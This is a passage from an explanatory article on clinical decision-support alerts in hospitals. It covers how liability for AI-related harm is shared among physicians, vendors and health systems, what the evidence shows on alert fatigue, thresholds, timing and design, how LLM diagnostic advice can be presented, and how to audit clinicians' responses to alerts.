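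A brief note that the patient had a normal temperature and another explanation for a fast pulse would give a jury evidence to weigh against a sepsis alert. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to reflect as well as to comply. However, checking the alert and writing the note take time, and a dismissed alert stays in the record even when the doctor had no time to do either.

### Who should pay

In 2025, Johns Hopkins researchers argued in JAMA Health Forum that blame "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. According to Bettelheim, the researchers observed that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

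Contracts can shift the risk to doctors too. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because the developer's license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In an opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a clinician objects to vendors' terms that put the whole risk of a model's mistakes on clinicians, and calls for "real indemnification," meaning the vendor would agree to cover legal losses its product causes.

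There is even less precedent for LLMs. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* says that courts have rarely held the organizations behind them liable, partly because many LLMs come with disclaimers or tell users to consult a medical professional. That advice makes little sense when the users are clinicians.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change this. In its earlier AI principles, the AMA called for limiting physicians' liability within current legal approaches, according to Imaging Technology News. In October 2026, it released a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

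In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It would hold organizations that require doctors to use a particular product responsible for harmful errors the product causes.

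The AMA's best argument is about errors that a doctor can't detect. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to see which data it used. Software that sorts patients by urgency can also underestimate how sick someone is before the doctor knows about the patient. Making the doctor pay for such errors wouldn't prevent them, but the developer or hospital might be able to.

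But the proposal depends on what "as intended" means. Most decision support comes with instructions for the clinician to review its advice. If skipping that review doesn't count as intended use, the law would protect only doctors who checked the advice, and many of them may already have a good defense. If it does count, the law would remove one of the reasons doctors have to check.

A law like this could also increase the pressure to agree with the advice. A doctor who followed wrong advice could blame the product for the patient's injury, but a doctor who wrongly rejected good advice couldn't, because the product was right. Following advice would become legally safer, with no change in the risk of rejecting it. Legislators could avoid this by protecting any doctor who reasonably checked the advice and recorded doing so, whether the doctor then followed or rejected it.

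Patients could also lose out. A malpractice claim against a doctor follows a familiar procedure, but a claim against a developer may require the patient to prove a fault inside a model that nobody can readily inspect. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, lists this difficulty among the problems courts face in assigning responsibility. The insurance and disclosure that the AMA proposes would help only if patients can first establish what went wrong.

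The groups that would take on more of the risk have different priorities. Health care providers want developers to be responsible for how their products perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk.

Hilbert also says US courts are already concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible." If that trend reaches medicine, doctors may need less new protection than the AMA wants. The Alabama case went the other way, and too few other cases exist to show which approach will prevail.

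Doctors disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

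## Designing alerts for the response they need

A hospital can change its alerts now, even though courts may take years to settle who is liable when advice goes wrong. For each alert, it can first decide whether it wants the clinician to act on the warning at once, make a brief check, or form a judgment before seeing the advice. It can then work through the rest of the design in order, from whether to alert at all to what action the alert offers.

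### Whether to alert at all

Hospitals have added many alerts without good evidence that patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomized trials and in 50 of 56 weaker studies, most of which compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced. Some of the improvements in the weaker studies would probably have happened without the alerts. Ten of the 13 trials didn't report what happened to patients.

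Hospitals can test whether an old alert needs to interrupt clinicians by replacing it with a passive notice. At the University of Iowa, a pop-up interrupted clinicians when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that after the hospital made the alert passive, clicks on it fell from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The median hold went from 81.5 hours to 85.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the interruptions had apparently done little to shorten holds.

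In another 2025 study, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and saw no significant change in prescribing. This isn't surprising, since 55% of the physicians they surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

These results don't prove that the alerts were useless, because an alert that prevents one serious injury a year would have no visible effect on a median. A hospital that is unsure can cut back on an alert before removing it, as some wards did with the alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports that wards could reduce their use of these alarms without meaningfully worse results than under usual care. The trial couldn't establish the same for wards that stopped using them.

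### Setting the threshold

Showing fewer alerts can make the remaining ones more effective. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested this in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions (*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*). After adjustment, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff more often monitored the risky combinations properly.

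However, only five of the nine units used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four apparently went from no alerts to a few good ones, so the 12% isn't purely the effect of removing bad alerts.

For a risk score, the hospital has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. Suppose a ward can choose between a lower threshold that produces 12 alerts a day, of which 20% are right, and a higher one that produces 5, of which 30% are right. The lower threshold finds 2.4 patients a day and the higher one finds 1.5, so only 0.9 of the 7 extra alerts (13%) are right. If each check takes five minutes, nurses spend 35 minutes a day on those extra alerts. The ward should decide whether that is a good use of their time, because the 20% average overstates how often the extra alerts are right.

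A hospital can find these numbers by first running the alert silently, recording when it fires without showing it to clinicians. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes such a test of a sinus infection alert, which fired 3,137 times before clinicians saw it. Once the alert became visible, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Advice on supportive care, which served as a comparison, barely changed (66% to 71%), so a general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the rise. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert.

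### Choosing who receives it

Drug alerts may be better sent to a pharmacist than to the doctor who wrote the prescription. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on these alerts. In the 22 studies that looked for actual changes to prescriptions, prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice that interrupted them in pop-ups and 61.6% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, was the only alternative that seemed to raise acceptance. Tiering, which means making alerts look or behave differently according to risk, did not seem to raise it, and neither did one-click corrections or requiring a reason for an override.

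This is fairly weak evidence against tiering, since a 2009 study cited in the review found that sorting interaction alerts by severity raised compliance. The case for pharmacists rests on four studies, mostly about antibiotics and kidney dosing. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups and filter out irrelevant warnings. If the filtering explains the result, prescribers accepted more advice because it was better. The hospital still has to pay for the pharmacists' time.

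Sending an alert to the wrong person can waste a lot of effort. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a Mayo Clinic alert that went off when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Staff had designed it to give infection control administrators a list of patients to review, but a later version also interrupted bedside nurses, who considered this outside their job. After the clinic changed its masking rules in 2023, the alert accounted for almost 10% of all overrides. The team recommended sending it only to the administrators, without a pop-up.

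Nurses may be more receptive than doctors to warnings that a patient is getting worse. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of early-warning systems in which nurses viewed the system more favorably than doctors did. That doesn't show that nurses responded better, but they are usually closer to the patient.

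### Choosing the moment

The blood pressure alert discussed earlier, for patients with kidney disease, appeared as soon as a primary care doctor opened the chart. The designers chose that moment because it was the only one common to every doctor's routine. One doctor objected, "Never met him yet." Another asked the hospital, in capital letters, to get rid of an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. A doctor can't sensibly change a treatment before measuring the patient's blood pressure, so bad timing probably caused many of the overrides.

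Mayo's most overridden alert had a similar fault. It reminded physicians to verify the drugs a patient had been taking before admission, but it went off if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished it. Clinicians took no action on 99% of 303,166 alerts in six months. Delaying the alert until the pharmacist finishes would probably prevent many of them without changing the medical content.

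Some decisions need more than one prompt. MGRI Blog's *Leveraging EHR Notifications to Improve Deprescribing and Medication Safety for Older Adults* describes a 2026 trial in which an alert prompted physicians to discuss stopping risky drugs with patients aged 65 or older. Compared with usual care, physicians were 40% more likely to reduce or stop the drugs if a reminder came at the patient's next visit, and 26% more likely if it came four weeks after the first message. The difference between the two schedules could be due to chance, but a reminder during a visit reaches the physician when they can talk to the patient.

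### How forceful to be, and what to offer

Interrupting clinicians doesn't always change what they order. In *Interruptive Electronic Alerts for Choosing Wisely Recommendations*, a randomized trial of pop-ups about five kinds of unnecessary care, clinicians who saw the alerts placed about as many unwanted orders as those whose alerts ran silently. The Northwestern alerts described earlier did reduce unnecessary prostate tests, so an alert's wording and other design choices seem to matter as well as the interruption.

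An alert can also offer an order that is ready to sign. The blood pressure alert came with the recommended drug already selected. Doctors who accepted it then had to sign the order, and *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows how often they did:

| Drug class | Signed when starting the drug | Signed when adjusting the dose |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors | 33% | 12% |
| Angiotensin receptor blockers | 38.8% | 14% |

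Adjusting a dose may require more knowledge of the patient, such as whether they take the pills they already have. But doctors signed only 16.6% of the orders to start hydrochlorothiazide, another blood pressure drug, so whether an order starts or adjusts a drug doesn't fully explain the difference in signing rates. A ready-made order makes most sense when one dose suits nearly everyone. For a dose change, the alert could show the current dose, recent blood pressures and kidney results, and leave the doctor to write the order.

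A drawback of this convenience is that doctors seem to have signed four of the drug orders by mistake. A patient discovered one of these mistakes after finding an unfamiliar drug in a visit summary. But counting only the orders signed inside the alert understates how useful it was, because doctors often followed the advice by ordering the drug separately. They placed orders in line with the advice in 49.9% of cases with the alert and 34.6% without it.

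An alert can change treatment without asking the doctor to accept one specific order. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a trial with 1,310 heart failure patients in which an alert showed doctors clinical details and the recommended types of drug the patient wasn't getting. Within 30 days, doctors added at least one type for 25.7% of patients with the alert and 18.7% without it.

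Offering a choice may help too. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a trial with 402 physicians, 62% switched from their current plan when shown two or more alternatives, compared with 44% when shown one. All of the alternatives were appropriate. The radiologists who did badly with a list of five diagnoses could not assume that every option was sound, so a list is safer for choosing among sound treatments than for diagnosing.

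### An allergy, a deteriorating patient and an LLM's diagnosis

These decisions lead to very different designs for three common alerts. The designs below are suggestions based on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested them as complete packages.

| Decision | Drug that caused anaphylaxis | Deterioration score on a ward | LLM's suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to alert | The record documents anaphylaxis to that ingredient | The score newly crosses a threshold the ward can handle | The LLM's diagnosis would change the treatment |
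| Recipient | Prescriber, with a pharmacist for exceptions | The patient's nurse | The doctor making the diagnosis |
| Moment | On choosing the drug | As soon as the score rises | After the doctor records a diagnosis, but before the patient hears the plan |
| Force | Hard stop | Message the nurse has to answer | Comparison without a pop-up |
| Action offered | Safer drugs | Repeat vital signs, then call a doctor if worried | Evidence for each diagnosis and a test to tell them apart |
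| Response wanted | Compliance | Brief bedside check | Judgment recorded beforehand |

Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, can kill within minutes, while switching to another drug usually does the patient little harm. In the earlier model, if preventing a reaction does 50 times as much good as a needless switch does harm, complying is better than checking even when only one alert in ten is correct. The prescriber can stop the order first and investigate the allergy afterward.

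This works only if the allergy record is specific. Software is good at matching a prescription to a recorded allergy. In tests cited by Patient Safety Solutions, US hospital systems scored 98.4% on drug-allergy checks in 2018, but only 33.2% on checks for drugs unsuitable for a patient's diagnosis. But the recorded allergy may be wrong, like the acetaminophen entries that were actually about an opioid. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses evidence that a patient has tolerated a drug to look for false alerts. A hard stop should therefore exclude mild side effects and drugs the patient has since taken safely. It also needs a pharmacist who can lift it quickly, because the near-hard stop on warfarin delayed treatment that patients needed.

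A deterioration score is wrong too often to justify immediate treatment, and a nurse can learn a lot by looking at the patient for a few minutes. A quick check also limits the delay for someone who really is getting worse. The alert and short discussion that Gallo and colleagues studied worked much like this. But the check has to stay brief and the alerts few. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. Some nurses switched off or ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled deterioration.

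A doctor can't check an LLM's diagnosis against a single fact, as they can with an allergy alert, and a quick look at the patient may only turn up findings that fit the diagnosis. Having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the LLM's reduces this risk, as long as the software doesn't pass their answer to the LLM. They are already thinking about the patient, so they lose little by waiting a minute for the advice. In an emergency, the advice should appear at once.

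This design is the least certain of the three, since the Everett trial gave some support to showing the advice first. But recording a diagnosis also lets the hospital see when the LLM changed a doctor's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

### Measuring whether the response was right

Hospitals rarely measure this. At the hospital studied in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an alert officially succeeded if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, whatever happened to patients. Other hospitals track acceptance rates, which count every agreement as a success. These rates also depend on how acceptance is measured. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which the rate was 18% based on the buttons clinicians clicked, but 47% based on later changes in the chart. Counting later changes is more complete,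 although doctors would have made some of them without the alert.

In a better audit, reviewers sample both the alerts that clinicians followed and those they rejected, and check whether each response was right. Suppose clinicians followed 300 of last month's 1,000 alerts. Reviewers examine 100 followed alerts and 100 rejected ones, and find that 80 of the followed alerts and 20 of the rejected ones were correct. Applying these rates to the whole month gives 240 correct alerts followed and 140 rejected, so clinicians followed 63% of the correct alerts. Without scaling, the figure would be 80%, which is much too high.

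Now suppose managers press clinicians to accept more alerts, and a second audit finds the results in the right-hand column:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 240 | 320 |
| Right advice rejected | 140 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 280 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 560 | 340 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 60% |
| Share of responses that were right | 80% | 66% |

The acceptance rate doubled while the share of right responses fell. Whether patients are worse off depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Clinicians followed right advice 80 more times and wrong advice 220 more times, so the campaign helped if following right advice did more than 2.75 times as much good as following wrong advice did harm. That might well be true for an allergy alert, but probably not for an alert that leads to surgery.

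Reviewers should first decide what the patient needed, using only what the clinician could have known at the time, and only then see the alert and the clinician's response. Otherwise the advice may sway them, as it may have swayed the panel that judged AI Consult's red alerts. Two reviewers should judge each case separately, and clinicians should be able to explain rejections that look wrong. The audit also needs to include some patients without alerts, or it will miss omission errors.

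Auditors should also check for the response the hospital wanted. For the deterioration score, they can check whether the nurse recorded new vital signs soon after the alert. A clinician's stated plan isn't enough evidence of a response. In research cited by Hussain and colleagues, only 36% of prescribers' stated intentions to monitor a patient were followed by any evidence of monitoring.

A hospital can't audit every alert this way, but it doesn't need to, because a few alerts can account for many of the overrides. At Mayo, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, and a panel of more than 30 experts reviewed the worst of them in a single session. But Mayo's method left out alerts that clinicians had acted on, so it couldn't find wrong advice that they followed. Rare alerts about serious dangers also deserve an audit, even though they are too rare to rank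 among the most often overridden.

### When to change or remove an alert

What to change depends on where the audit finds the mistakes:

| Audit result | Change to try |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly wrong and mostly rejected | Raise the threshold, use more patient data, or remove the alert |
| Advice mostly right but often rejected | Change the recipient or the timing before adding force |
| Advice often wrong but still followed | Remove ready-made orders and require a check, or switch the alert off until someone fixes it |
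| Advice right and followed, but clinicians do the same without it | Make it passive or remove it |

An audit alone can't identify the alerts in the last row, because it doesn't show what clinicians would have done without them. The hospital can identify them by silencing an alert on randomly chosen wards and comparing care there with care on the other wards. The audit's numbers are also rough with 100 cases in each sample. If reviewers find that the advice was right in 20 of 100 rejected alerts, the true share could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%, so a borderline result is a reason to review more cases before removing an alert.

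Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the results. The Mayo team concluded that every alert needs an owner in the clinical practice after it goes live. VUMC (2022), the news site of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes a program in which staff reviewed 20% of the hospital's alerts in two three-month rounds. They removed some and changed others, which cut the total by about 71,000 alerts a week, or 15%.

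One review of an alert isn't enough, because both alerts and clinicians change. According to *Reducing the receipt of contraindicated medications in patients with Parkinson disease*, an alert about drugs that are unsafe in Parkinson's disease nearly halved their use in its first three months but reduced it much less over the next nine. A hospital that audited the alert only at three months would have greatly overestimated its effect over the year. Pharmacists had been more involved at the start, which probably explains part of the early success.

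Later audits can also find different problems. In the review by Newton and colleagues, concerns about inaccurate patient data rarely appeared until clinicians had used a system for at least seven months, and workarounds were mostly a problem in older systems. Yet none of the studies done more than two years after a system's introduction mentioned user feedback or monitoring as an influence on whether clinicians used it, so hospitals seem to stop asking about an alert around the time clinicians know it best.
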